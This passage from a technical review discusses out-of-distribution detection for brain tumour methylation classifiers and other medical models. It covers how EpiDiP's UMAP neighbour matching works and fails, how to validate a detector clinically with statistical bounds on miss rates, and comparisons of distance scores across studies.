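Version 12.8 assigned 4,137 of the other 17,464 tumours, or 24%, to common types of glioblastoma and astrocytoma that the older version already covered. A low score from the older classifier therefore often meant that its training data had too little variety within a known type, not that the tumour belonged to a new type. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* describes a similar change with an intermediate version, 12.5, which gave high scores to more of the tumours in a national series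 of children's cases, whether or not the samples had many tumour cells.

Sill and colleagues think that few clearly distinct brain tumour types remain undiscovered. They estimate from 14 rare subclasses that, at 1,236 samples a month, collecting ten cases of a typical rare type takes 2.9 years. The classifier could therefore receive samples of a new type for several years before it has a class for them. The estimate may be too optimistic for low- and middle-income countries, which contributed few samples.

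### How EpiDiP matches a sample

EpiDiP is the public website, and NanoDiP is the software behind it. For a sample measured on an array, the program works as follows.

1. **Choose the sites.** It keeps the sites with the highest standard deviation across the collection. A site with a value near 0.9 in every sample has a standard deviation near 0 and drops out. A site at 0.1 in half the samples and 0.9 in the other half has a standard deviation of 0.4 and stays.
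2. **Draw the map.** UMAP turns the new profile and about 30,000 others into points on a plane, placing similar profiles close together.
3. **Find the neighbours.** The program takes the 15 nearest points that carry a tumour label and skips unlabelled ones.
4. **Read the majority.** The most common label among the 15 becomes the suggested class.

Suppose the 15 neighbours are eight glioblastomas of subtype RTK II, five of subtype RTK I and two of the mesenchymal subtype. The suggested class is then RTK II, but only eight neighbours support it, while all 15 belong to the glioblastoma superclass, which combines the subtypes. A pathologist could rely more on the superclass than on the subtype.

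The report shows the 15 neighbours on the map, a pie chart of their labels and a copy number profile, which shows the parts of the chromosomes that the tumour has gained or lost. The program calculates this profile from the same measurement but without the methylation values, so the profile provides a partly independent check. Many glioblastomas, for instance, have gained chromosome 7 and lost chromosome 10. If a sample lies among glioblastomas but lacks these changes, the match may be wrong, or the sample may contain too few tumour cells.

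The method has no training step, so a laboratory can cover a newly described tumour type by adding labelled samples to the reference data. The classifier's developers must train and validate a new version to do the same. Hench and colleagues still advise a laboratory that builds its own reference collection to test it first on separate validation samples.

NanoDiP can also use nanopore sequencing, which reads DNA strands as they pass through tiny pores. The Basel laboratory needs about 90 minutes to report a result after the tissue arrives, so the surgeon can get it during the operation. The method gave the same class as the final diagnosis in 269 of 377 cases (71%) and the same superclass in 313 (83%). Most mismatches came from samples with few tumour cells or strong inflammation.

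### The degraded-DNA flag

DNA breaks down in old or badly preserved tissue, which distorts the array's values and makes the copy number profile noisy. If most of a new sample's 15 neighbours are labelled DNADEG (degraded DNA), the laboratory does not pass the profile to a trained classifier, which might confidently assign a class to a faulty measurement. The laboratory then adds the sample to the collection as another DNADEG reference. The flag covers more forms of damage as the laboratory processes more samples, but a wrongly rejected sample also becomes a reference and can lead to further wrong rejections.

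The majority rule makes the flag easy to apply but hides borderline cases. A sample with eight degraded neighbours is rejected and one with seven is not, although their quality may be almost the same. Showing the pathologist the count would help, as would checking the noise in the copy number profile before deciding. Hench and colleagues report no error rate for the flag, so it's unclear how many usable samples it rejects or how many damaged ones it misses.

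### How well matching worked

Hench and colleagues compared matching with the 91-class classifier on 798 brain tumours from their routine work. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the integrated diagnosis, which combines microscopy, molecular tests and clinical information. They took the classifier's highest-scoring class as its answer, without any cut-off. For matching, they used the 2,801 Heidelberg references as the only labelled points on a map of 18,433 samples.

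| Method | Correct class | Correct superclass |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 694 (87%) | 780 (98%) |
| Matching, best result | 615 (77%) | 737 (92%) |
| Matching, average for 10,000 to 75,000 sites | 69% | 89% |

Matching achieved its best results at different settings, reaching 77% with 1,000 sites and 92% with 75,000. Hench and colleagues found these settings by trying eleven numbers of sites on the same 798 tumours, which makes the best results somewhat optimistic. The averages are a better guide to what a new laboratory could expect. In a later test with a larger map, matching was correct for about 80% of classes and 95% of superclasses, and removing up to 11,000 samples from the map made little difference.

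The classifier was clearly better, making 18 errors at the superclass level while matching made at least 61. One likely reason is that the trees can use any combination of sites that separates two subtypes, while UMAP has to fit the relations among thousands of samples into two dimensions. Hench and colleagues themselves prefer trained classifiers for close distinctions, such as those between medulloblastoma groups 3 and 4.

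This comparison doesn't measure the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) samples, because all 798 tumours belonged to types that the classifier covers. A second test comes closer. It used 156 tumours that neither the Heidelberg brain classifier nor a similar sarcoma classifier covers, mostly carcinomas and their metastases. The results were as follows:

| Result of matching | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
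| Would have contributed significantly to the diagnosis | 126 | 81% |
| Would have misled the pathologist | 2 | 1% |
| Resembled inflamed or reactive tissue, so the tumour's origin stayed unknown | 6 | 4% |
| Resembled degraded DNA | 11 | 7% |
| Matched no established reference group | 11 | 7% |

The 126 useful results came about because the collection includes carcinomas from many organs. But Hench and colleagues judged after the fact whether a match would have helped. They also included only tumours whose diagnosis other evidence had confirmed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

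In both misleading results, the tumour grouped with well-established references of the wrong type. Hench and colleagues give the example of very undifferentiated cancers, which have lost most features of their original tissue. A distance threshold might not have flagged these tumours, since a sample can lie close to the wrong references.

The 11 tumours that matched nothing are the most relevant to OOD detection, but Hench and colleagues give no numerical rule for identifying them. Their two warning signs are a position between clusters and copy number changes that don't fit the suggested type. Another laboratory could look for the same signs but could not calculate how often it would raise a false alarm.

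### Why the map has no distance for novelty

Flagging any sample that lies far from all clusters on the map is unreliable, because UMAP removes most of the information about how far apart samples were before projection.

UMAP first finds each sample's k nearest neighbours in the original data and gives each of them a weight. With d₁ for the distance to the nearest neighbour and dⱼ for the distance to the j-th, the weight is

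wⱼ = exp(−(dⱼ − d₁) / σ).

The program chooses σ separately for each sample, so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Subtracting d₁ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1 however far away it is. Dividing by σ then adjusts for how widely the other neighbours are spread. With k = 4, the weights must add up to 2, and three very different samples get the same ones:

| Sample | Distances to its four nearest neighbours | σ | Weights |
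|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.64 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
| Ten times as far away | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 16.4 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
| Very far from everything | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 1.64 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |

If the OOD score were the distance to the fourth-nearest neighbour, the three samples would score 4, 40 and 104, but their UMAP weights do not distinguish them.

The next step does not correct this. UMAP calculates two weights for each link between two samples, one from each end, and combines weights a and b into a + b − ab. An isolated sample's link to its nearest reference has a weight of 1 when calculated from the sample's end. The reference has many closer neighbours, so the weight calculated from its end is 0. The combined weight is therefore 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.

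UMAP then arranges the points on the plane so that strongly linked ones lie close together. The isolated sample has strong links only to members of existing clusters, and these links pull it towards them. Hench and colleagues report that UMAP tends to put a one-of-a-kind sample with the best-matching class rather than in an empty part of the map, and that this can cause misclassification.

They also point out that the method gives no confidence scores. The share of neighbours with the same label is not the probability that the label is right. If UMAP places an isolated tumour in the middle of a glioblastoma cluster, all 15 neighbours will be glioblastomas and the pie chart will show 100%. The program also skips unlabelled points, so it could report the nearest labelled type even if a tumour lies among unlabelled cases of its own unknown type.

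Such maps can help researchers recognise a new tumour type once several cases have arrived, but they are unreliable as a warning for the first one. Several tumours of the same new type are one another's nearest neighbours, so their strongest links hold them together in a separate cluster. The first tumour of that type has no others like it to form a cluster with.

A laboratory can avoid the problem by calculating its OOD score before the projection, from the selected sites or from an embedding such as the one Alom and colleagues used. It can then set a threshold with a calibration set and use the map only to show similar cases. This adds little computation, because UMAP has to find nearest neighbours in the original data anyway.

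### Keeping the map fixed

EpiDiP recalculates its map whenever someone uploads new array data, so every point can move. A sample may have different neighbours next month even if its profile and the labels stay the same. This makes the method harder to validate, since the laboratory tests it on one map and then uses it with a later one.

*A MAGIBU-based model for pediatric and juvenile CNS tumors* (2026) presents an alternative from a children's hospital in Florence. MAGIBU places each new profile on a fixed map of brain tumour references, then lists the three closest subclasses using a vote among five neighbours. The references don't move when a new sample arrives, so the laboratory can test one version of the map and keep using it until it builds another.

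MAGIBU also estimates the value at each missing site from measured sites within 500 base pairs, whereas the Basel software fills in 0.49. Neighbouring sites often have similar methylation, so this should preserve more of the real differences between samples when measured neighbours exist.

A fixed map doesn't solve the problem of novelty. UMAP places a new sample by its links to the references and calculates those links from relative distances, so even an isolated tumour still lands near some reference. Fixing the map also removes one advantage of the Basel method. If the program places every new sample separately, samples from two patients with the same unknown tumour type have no link to each other and cannot form a new cluster. The laboratory would have to rebuild the map from time to time to find such groups.

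The paper compares MAGIBU with version 12.8.1 of the Heidelberg classifier, with EpiDiP and with Methylscape, a classifier from the US National Institutes of Health. EpiDiP was run with 50,000 sites to match MAGIBU. This makes the comparison fairer, but EpiDiP's reference data cover cancers from the whole body and MAGIBU's cover only those of the central nervous system, so a difference in their results would not show whether fixing the map helped.

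### Using matching beside a classifier

Matching is weaker than the classifier on tumours that the classifier covers, so it makes a poor replacement. But it can suggest a type for a tumour that the classifier has no class for, recognise a damaged sample, and show the pathologist earlier patients with similar profiles. Hench and colleagues call the closest matches "digital twin tumours". Even an unlabelled twin can help if its record contains a clinical history or a later diagnosis.

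A laboratory could also flag a sample when the two methods disagree. Among the 798 familiar tumours, the classifier got the superclass wrong 18 times, and matching, in its best setting, got it wrong 61 times. The two methods therefore disagreed on at least 43 tumours, if matching repeated every classifier error with the same wrong answer, and at most 79, if they never erred on the same tumour. This means the rule would flag between 5% and 10% of familiar tumours. For single classes, the same calculation gives between 10% and 36%, which would be too many for most laboratories to review, so disagreement is more useful as a warning at the superclass level.

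Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it may appear, because both use the same profile. If the tissue contains few tumour cells, or if someone has swapped two samples, both methods can give the same wrong answer. They may also share reference data, as they did in the Basel comparison.

Another option is to add a second classifier. *Methylation profiling* (2026), a dataset record on 205 samples, reports that using a neural network called crossNN together with the Heidelberg classifier improved diagnostic accuracy by about 10%. This is useful for known tumours, but two classifiers with similar lists of classes can both assign a tumour whose type is on neither list to the same wrong class. A wide reference collection may contain the tumour's real type.

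Neither approach replaces examining the tissue under a microscope. Moosa and colleagues also tested ten brain lesions that were not tumours. Methylscape gave four of them a score above 0.9 at its broadest level, three of them for low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. Those three lesions were a malformation of blood vessels, a lesion of the genetic disease tuberous sclerosis, and an area of abnormally developed brain tissue. The Heidelberg classifier did better on the same samples, and all its scores above 0.3 correctly indicated normal tissue.

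Methylscape also shows each sample on a UMAP plot, but the plot would help here only if it included similar malformations under their own labels. In Qatar, a second look at the stained tissue confirmed the error. If doctors had accepted the three results, they could have treated children for cancer they did not have.

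## Validating the detector as a clinical test

Another hospital can't learn from the Basel results how many foreign samples a distance flag would miss. A laboratory that plans to hold back reports because of such a flag has to measure this itself, as it would for any other diagnostic test.

### Writing the protocol

The laboratory should write the protocol before it scores any test sample, starting with the intended use. A brain tumour laboratory could write, "The detector checks array profiles of brain tumour tissue before version 12.8 of the Heidelberg classifier reports a class. A flag holds the report until a specialist has reviewed the sample."

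The protocol must also define what counts as foreign. If a new model of array makes the detector flag an ordinary glioblastoma, the flag is false if the detector is meant to find new tumour types, but correct if it is meant to stop any kind of measurement on which nobody has tested the classifier. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that medical evaluations should measure separately how well a detector recognises changed recording conditions, because this can matter as much as detecting new diseases.

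The laboratory then keeps the embedding, references, score and threshold fixed until the test is over. AUROC and FPR95 cannot show how well the fixed threshold works, because neither measure uses it. For example, if a threshold meant to flag 5% of familiar samples flags 15% at a new hospital, neither measure would show the increase.

Familiar test samples should come from hospitals that contributed no data to the reference or calibration sets, because a detector can fail at new hospitals. Models that predict sepsis from intensive-care records often do, as Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*.

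In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) followed this advice with a network that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. They trained it on 317 scans from one public dataset and took their 140 familiar test scans from another. However, they chose these 140 from 211 partly for image quality, which probably made the test easier. A laboratory should test every eligible sample in order of arrival, including those of poor quality.

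Foreign samples are harder to obtain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues suggest using patients who don't meet the model's eligibility criteria, or withholding a group of eligible patients from training. They tested six detectors on records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam, for a model that predicts whether discharged patients will return to the unit or die. The foreign groups included patients on ventilators and patients with COVID-19. For COVID-19, the best detector reached an AUROC above 90%, and three others exceeded 70%.

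They also tested whether scores rose gradually as patients became less familiar. The familiar group were patients on their last day in the unit, and the foreign groups were patients further from discharge. The AUROC rose with the number of days before discharge for five of the six detectors. A tumour laboratory could run a similar check using samples with fewer and fewer tumour cells.

For a tumour classifier, the most informative foreign samples come from classes withheld on purpose:

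1. Remove one class from the training data, the references and the calibration set.
2. Retrain the network, embed the references again and set a new threshold.
3. Score the withheld samples and count those that the detector fails to flag.
4. Repeat this for other classes, and then for whole families of related classes.

A class withheld to test the detector must be removed from the network's training data as well as the references. Otherwise the network will have learned features that set the class apart, and the test will overstate the detector's performance. Withholding one subclass creates near-OOD samples, because closely related subclasses stay in the collection, while withholding a whole family makes the task easier.

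Each repetition tests a different network, and Rainey and colleagues found that networks of the same design can give very different flag rates. The results therefore describe the method rather than the final network. The laboratory still has to test the final network on tumours that belong to none of its classes.

The test should also include real faults from the laboratory's own archive, such as degraded DNA. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan mention scans of other body parts that a hospital's image system sends to a lung program by mistake. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested detectors separately on unrelated images, badly prepared images and images of unseen conditions. The detectors did well on some groups but failed on images close to the training data, a failure that an overall average could have hidden.

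Artificial faults are useful when real ones are rare. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) multiplied a single measurement in intensive-care records by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a unit error might. For one of their networks, the Mahalanobis distance detected the altered records with an AUROC of 74% at a factor of 10 and 91% at a factor of 1,000. A simple limit on each measurement would catch many such errors, so the laboratory should apply one before the distance check.

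The final report should give counts, including:

- the number of foreign samples tested and missed, for each class and each type of fault
- the number of missed samples that also had a classifier score high enough for the laboratory to report the class
- the number of false flags, for each hospital, instrument and tumour family
- the number of diagnoses that changed because of a flag, and whether each change was right
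- the number of samples left out, with reasons

The second count matters most for patient safety, because neither the distance check nor the confidence cut-off would stop these samples.

### How many foreign samples to test

A test with no misses does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all of n independent foreign samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so

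p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 33 samples and no misses, the bound is 8.7%. A detector that misses one foreign sample in twelve would still have a chance of more than 5% of passing such a test without a miss. The bound is higher if the detector misses a sample:

| Foreign samples tested | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 39.3% |
| 33 | 0 | 8.7% |
| 33 | 1 | 13.6% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
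| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

When there are no misses, 3/n is a good approximation for all but the smallest tests.

The formula requires independent samples, so three biopsies from one patient should not count as three. Samples of the same tumour type also provide less information than samples of different types, because a detector that misses one is likely to miss the others. If all 59 samples in a test belong to one type, a perfect result is weak evidence that the detector will catch the next unknown type. A laboratory should therefore include as many foreign types as it can, even if it has only a few samples of each.

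Foreign samples are rare in routine work. If they make up 2% of arrivals, a laboratory would have to process about 2,950 samples to find 59 foreign ones. It can instead collect foreign samples from archives and partner hospitals, and use routine arrivals to measure the false-flag rate. Testing 300 familiar samples gives a rough estimate of that rate. If the detector flags 15 of them, or 5%, the true rate probably lies between 3% and 8%.

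### The St. Jude study

Alom and colleagues had two networks, one that sorted brain tumours into 91 classes and one that sorted sarcomas into 65. They tested each network on the other's tumours, which they treated as outside its training distribution. The sarcoma dataset had 1,086 samples, of which they used 832 for training.

They compared five scores, all calculated from an inner layer of the network: the angle to a class direction (the subspace score), the mean distance to the five nearest references, the Mahalanobis distance, the squared distance from the average of all training samples, and the size of the error when a linear model (ridge regression) tried to reconstruct each embedding.

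The results below are for 50,000 methylation sites and embeddings of 500 numbers. "False flags" means the share of familiar samples flagged when the threshold catches 95% of foreign ones.

| Score | AUROC, sarcomas familiar | False flags | AUROC, brain tumours familiar | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 0.976 | 6.9% | 0.957 | 13.4% |
| kNN | 0.974 | 7.8% | 0.951 | 20.9% |
| Ridge regression | 0.931 | 31.8% | 0.854 | 59.7% |
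| Mahalanobis | 0.910 | 47.3% | 0.843 | 61.3% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.928 | 55.3% | 0.956 | 19.3% |
| Squared distance | 0.905 | 38.1% | 0.854 | 50.8% |
| Squared distance, normalised | 0.863 | 70.7% | 0.901 | 34.4% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which sometimes differ from its text. For example, with sarcomas as the familiar samples, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.6066 in the text but 0.9099 in the table.

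The table's figure is also doubtful. The same row gives a detection error of 0.2618, which the paper defines as the average of the miss rate and the false-flag rate at the best threshold. With a detection error of e, the AUROC can be at most 1 − 2e², which is 0.863 here. The row for brain tumours has the same problem. Whichever figure is right, the plain Mahalanobis distance was clearly worse than the two leading scores, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

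Alom and colleagues recommend the subspace score, but its lead over kNN is small. With sarcomas as the familiar samples, the two differ by 0.002 in AUROC. The false-flag rates are consistent with 17 false flags in 245 samples for the subspace score and 10 in 129 for kNN. With so few false flags, the true rates could be from about 4% to 11% for the subspace score and from about 4% to 14% for kNN.

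These counts also suggest that the two scores were tested on different familiar samples. The holdout set, which Alom and colleagues kept for testing, contained 129 sarcomas. Adding the 116 validation samples, which they used to help decide when to stop training, gives 245. With brain tumours as the familiar samples, the rates fit 80 of 597 for the subspace score and 67 of 320 for kNN. The subspace score may still be better, but a fair comparison would use the same samples for both.

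The subspace score did well even though Alom and colleagues don't describe any of the last-layer changes that Zaeemzadeh and colleagues made. This suggests the score can work on an ordinary classifier, so a laboratory could include it in a comparison without retraining its network.

Normalisation greatly improved the Mahalanobis distance when brain tumours were the familiar samples, bringing its AUROC level with that of the subspace score. When sarcomas were the familiar samples, normalisation raised the AUROC only slightly and also increased the false flags, possibly because the sarcoma network had only 832 training samples for estimating a covariance matrix for 500 features, while the brain network had 2,204.

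Alom and colleagues also chose the number of sites and the length of the embedding based on how well the detector worked, which makes their best results somewhat optimistic. They write that embeddings of 500 numbers consistently did better than those of 200. But in their table for brain tumours, the subspace score has an AUROC of 0.966 with 200 numbers and 0.957 with 500.

The study's main limitation is that most sarcomas differ greatly from brain tumours and the two datasets came from different array models. Neither experiment withheld a brain tumour class to test whether the detector could find it among other brain tumours. In the brain dataset, 72 samples of tumour types shared by both datasets had low scores, but this is only partly reassuring about the effect of the array. The paper reports 98 such samples elsewhere, and it's unclear what happened to the other 26. The scores of the shared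 types were also significantly higher than those of the sarcoma training samples.

If 20 of 1,000 samples were foreign, the brain tumour detector would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag about 131 others, even on this relatively easy contrast.

Of the study's 33 clinical samples from outside the classifier's training data, 27 were measured on an older array model and 6 on a newer one. The deployed classifier had given 14 of the 33 a confidence above 0.9, including 11 from the older array and 3 from the newer one. With the sarcoma network, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.973 on the older array and 0.980 on the newer one.

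A threshold that catches 95% of the 27 samples can miss only one, so it must flag at least 10 of the 11 confident ones. On the newer array it must flag all six. The detector could therefore have stopped at least 13 of the 14 most dangerous results, but it would also have flagged 9.0% of familiar samples for the older array and 4.1% for the newer one.

These are good results, but they don't show how the detector would perform in routine use. Alom and colleagues chose the 33 samples because the deployed classifier had failed on them, so 14 in 33 doesn't estimate how often foreign samples in general get high confidence. The false-flag rates were also measured at thresholds that depend on those same samples, whereas a hospital has to choose its threshold before such samples arrive. For the newer array, even if the detector caught all six samples, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

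The familiar samples in this test came from the public sarcoma dataset, not St. Jude, so a detector that only recognised differences between the two laboratories would also have done well. The clinical samples had a median OOD score of about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the brain tumours. The clinical samples may be less like sarcomas than brain tumours are, or laboratory differences may account for part of the distance. Scoring ordinary sarcomas from St. Jude would settle this.

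It is also unclear whether the detector's sarcoma references suit the classifier that was deployed. Alom and colleagues cite a study of brain tumour classifiers for the deployed classifier, but they compare its confidence on the clinical samples with its confidence on sarcomas. If it was trained on brain tumours, a sample's distance from the sarcoma references does not show that the sample was outside its training distribution.

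The detector did match a few clinical samples to its reference data. Alom and colleagues describe these samples as closely related to known types, driven by similar genetic changes and found both in the brain and elsewhere in the body. They are near-OOD samples, the group least tested in the study.

### Medical images and patient records

OpenMIBOOD, the benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, shows how much a difference in equipment can make a detector look better than it is. It has three parts, each with its own classifier. One distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes in tissue sections, another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the last separates Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain scans.

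The best of the 24 methods combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network and reached an average AUROC of 96% on near-OOD images. But it did much better when the images came from another species, scanner and institution than when only the cancer type had changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the method mostly detected differences in recording conditions, which affect the early layers of the network. The method also used known foreign images to set the weight given to each layer's distance.

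The surgical videos test the detector on a real artefact, the smoke that forms when surgeons seal tissue with heat. The kNN score had an AUROC of only 34% for smoky images, so it usually placed them closer to the reference data than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that moderate smoke often appears away from the instruments, in areas that matter little for identifying instruments, the task the network was trained on.

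Classifier confidence was also misleading in these videos. When the network identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images from robotic surgery on pigs.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that detectors for patient records also caught obvious changes better than subtle ones. They trained networks to predict death in hospital using two public databases of intensive-care patients, one with 54,826 patients after filtering and the other with 18,180. When the detectors had to distinguish patients in the training database from those in the other, the best detectors came close to a perfect AUROC. When the networks were trained on patients over 70 and the detectors had to identify younger ones, every detector's AUROC was between 44% and 57%.

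This near-chance result may partly reflect the data rather than the detectors, because a patient aged 69 can have the same measurements as one aged 71. Failing to flag such a patient does no harm if the classifier's prediction is still accurate. A near-OOD test should therefore also report whether the classifier performed worse on the foreign group.

The ranking of scores changed between these fields, and sometimes between tests within one field. The table gives the AUROC for each:

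| Test | kNN | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue sections, near-OOD | 61.6% | 63.2% | 52.2% | 55.9% |
| Surgical videos, near-OOD | 55.4% | 76.5% | 67.7% | 50.2% |
| Brain scans, near-OOD | 97.7% | 96.2% | 71.7% | 53.5% |
| Patient records, second database foreign | 91.2% | 96.9% | 45.8% | 63.6% |
| Patient records, other hospital units foreign | 57.7% | 74.0% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
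| The same test with a transformer | 78.6% | 77.8% | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Methylation, sarcomas familiar | 97.4% | 91.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Methylation, brain tumours familiar | 95.1% | 84.3% | not tested | not tested |

The first three rows come from Gutbrod and colleagues, the next three from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, and the last two from Alom and colleagues. The first two patient-record rows are for a residual network, which passes information directly between distant layers.

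The Mahalanobis distance did better than kNN on surgical videos and most patient records, but kNN did better on methylation data. The relative Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the plain version on ImageNet but worse in every test here. Changing only the network raised kNN's result from 57.7% to 78.6% on the same patients. A laboratory that compares scores on its own data should then measure the chosen score's performance on samples left out of the comparison.

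Softmax confidence varied even more. With a simple network, its AUROC on one of the patient databases was 13%, so out-of-distribution patients usually got more confident predictions than in-distribution ones. With the transformer, the AUROC was 66%, probably because the transformer was less overconfident far from its training data.

Feature-based scores perform best on medical images, while output-based scores perform best on ordinary photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that this is because medical images vary less and medical classifiers have fewer classes, which may keep familiar images closer together in the embedding. This remains a hypothesis, and the reason about fewer classes does not apply to a methylation classifier with 91 or 184 classes.

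Training on known foreign examples can improve near-OOD detection. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained a random forest to separate familiar lung scans from foreign ones, using features from around each suspected tumour. It reached an AUROC above 93% on chest scans with other conditions, such as blood clots in the lungs, and above 99% on scans of the abdomen. They report good results with as few as 20 foreign scans. They also tested the detector on kinds of scan left out of its training. This is essential for any method of this type, because otherwise the test shows only that the detector recognises kinds of foreign scan it has already seen.

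### Measuring the effect on diagnosis

A detector can catch most foreign samples without improving many diagnoses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 samples are foreign and 5 of these get a high classifier score. Pathologists recognise 3 of the 5 under the microscope. If the detector flags 4 of the 5, including one of the two the pathologists missed, it prevents one wrong diagnosis. With a false-flag rate of 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 familiar samples.

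The benefit also depends on whether the classifier is less reliable on flagged samples. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, studied this in two clinical uses, predicting which patients are likely to fall and comparing the quality of intensive care units. In both, predictions were worse for out-of-distribution patients. A hospital could therefore waste fall-prevention measures on the wrong patients, or misjudge a unit that treats many unusual patients.

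The thesis also proposes identifying shifted cases when a hospital tests a model developed elsewhere. If accuracy drops, the hospital can see whether the model does worse on all patients or mainly on those unlike its training data. A tumour laboratory can make the same comparison by reporting the classifier's accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged samples.

Withholding results makes a classifier look more accurate. Suppose it classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, and the detector withholds 100 results, 60 of them wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% for all patients to 95.6% for the 900 who receive a result. But the hospital still has to diagnose the other 100, including 40 whom the classifier had classified correctly. A study should therefore report both the accuracy of the released results and the share of patients who received one.

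This matters for TRUECAM, a system that adds safety checks to existing classifiers of digitised tissue slides. According to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026), it detects inputs outside the classifier's scope, removes ambiguous regions of the slide and uses conformal prediction to keep the diagnostic error rate within an acceptable range. Vanderbilt Health, whose researchers helped develop TRUECAM, illustrates the problem of out-of-scope inputs with a classifier of African mammals that confidently labels a South American jaguar as a leopard.

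The TRUECAM paper appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. The researchers tested TRUECAM mainly on distinguishing subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer, but also on breast, brain and kidney cancers and a task with 46 cancer classes. PolyU reports that classifiers were consistently more accurate with TRUECAM than without it. This supports using the checks together but does not show how much of the gain comes from detecting foreign inputs. PolyU's announcement gives no miss rate or false-flag rate for the detector, so a hospital could not tell from it whether the detector meets the hospital's own limits.

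To measure how the detector affects diagnosis, a hospital can ask pathologists to record a diagnosis from the usual evidence, including the classifier's answer. It then shows them the detector's flag and the nearest references, and they record whether they would change the diagnosis or order another test. A separate panel that doesn't see the flags establishes the correct diagnosis. The hospital can then count the diagnoses that pathologists corrected or made worse after seeing the flag, and the extra tests and delays it caused.

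The panel must also review some unflagged samples, because otherwise nobody will discover the foreign ones that the detector accepted. If the panel reviews 299 randomly selected unflagged samples and finds no foreign ones, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of unflagged samples are foreign.

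## Where distance misleads for a narrow classifier

A distance check measures whether an input resembles the references. People reading the result usually want to know whether the classifier's answer is right. Resemblance and correctness often coincide, but a classifier can label an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In the radar study by Rainey and colleagues, the detector flagged roughly half to nine-tenths of the simulated images without added noise, but the four networks classified 92% to 98% of these correctly. One network was more accurate on the flagged images (92%) than on the unflagged ones (83%).

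The detector also left many errors unflagged. On 1,345 real radar images, the results were as follows:

| Network | Misclassified images | Of these, not flagged | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 417 | 223 | 53% |
| B | 271 | 143 | 53% |
| C | 254 | 195 | 77% |
| D | 172 | 76 | 44% |

The detector was better than chance. For network A, it flagged 30% of the images and caught 47% of the errors. But it missed about half of the errors with most of these networks, and three-quarters with network C.

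Rainey and colleagues also compared 50 networks on four sets of radar images. Networks with fewer flagged images tended to be more accurate only on the real images, and the correlation there was weak (0.36 with k = 1). They conclude that distance is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

Flagging an input can be justified even when the classifier's answer is right. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that an artefact can hide the features a diagnosis depends on, so a correct answer is only a coincidence. Coincidence can't explain the classifier's accuracy on the simulated radar images, because guessing among ten vehicle classes would be right only about 10% of the time.

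A shift may be harmless if the detector flags many inputs at once after a change in equipment or preprocessing, and reviewers agree with the classifier on nearly all of them. The laboratory can then measure the classifier's accuracy on the new inputs and, if it is still high, add some of them to the reference data.

Errors on familiar inputs are harder to notice because nobody reviews unflagged samples. They appear later, when diagnoses are corrected, and often involve the same few similar classes. Low classifier confidence is a better warning of these errors than distance. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found that probability scores were best at catching ordinary mistakes. They tested this separately from the detection of foreign images, and left misclassified familiar images out of the detection test so that catching ordinary mistakes could not improve a score's result there.

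### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues make the stronger argument that distance in a classifier's features cannot reliably show that an input comes from outside the training distribution, let alone that the classifier's answer is wrong.

Suppose a share π of all inputs is foreign. The odds that an input x is foreign are then

π · p_out(x) / ((1 − π) · p_in(x)),

where p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and foreign inputs at x. The references provide information only about p_in. If foreign inputs are concentrated where familiar ones are also common, a low distance can be misleading. If foreign inputs are even rarer than familiar ones in some sparse region, a high distance there is misleading too.

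Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. Familiar values average 0, foreign values average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Using the distance from 0 as the OOD score gives an AUROC of 0.855, while using the value itself, so that only high values count as suspicious, gives 0.921. The second score is better because it doesn't flag low familiar values. Even a perfect description of the familiar data therefore doesn't give the best detector.

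But the second score works only because the foreign values are known to be high. If their average were −2 instead, the second score's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while distance would still reach 0.855. A laboratory that doesn't know whether the next foreign class will have high or low values has good reason to prefer distance, which works moderately well in both cases.

The same conflict appeared in a real network trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with a matrix that treats all directions alike. As they did, the model of the familiar images became less accurate, but detection of unfamiliar ones steadily improved.

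They also tested several common remedies:

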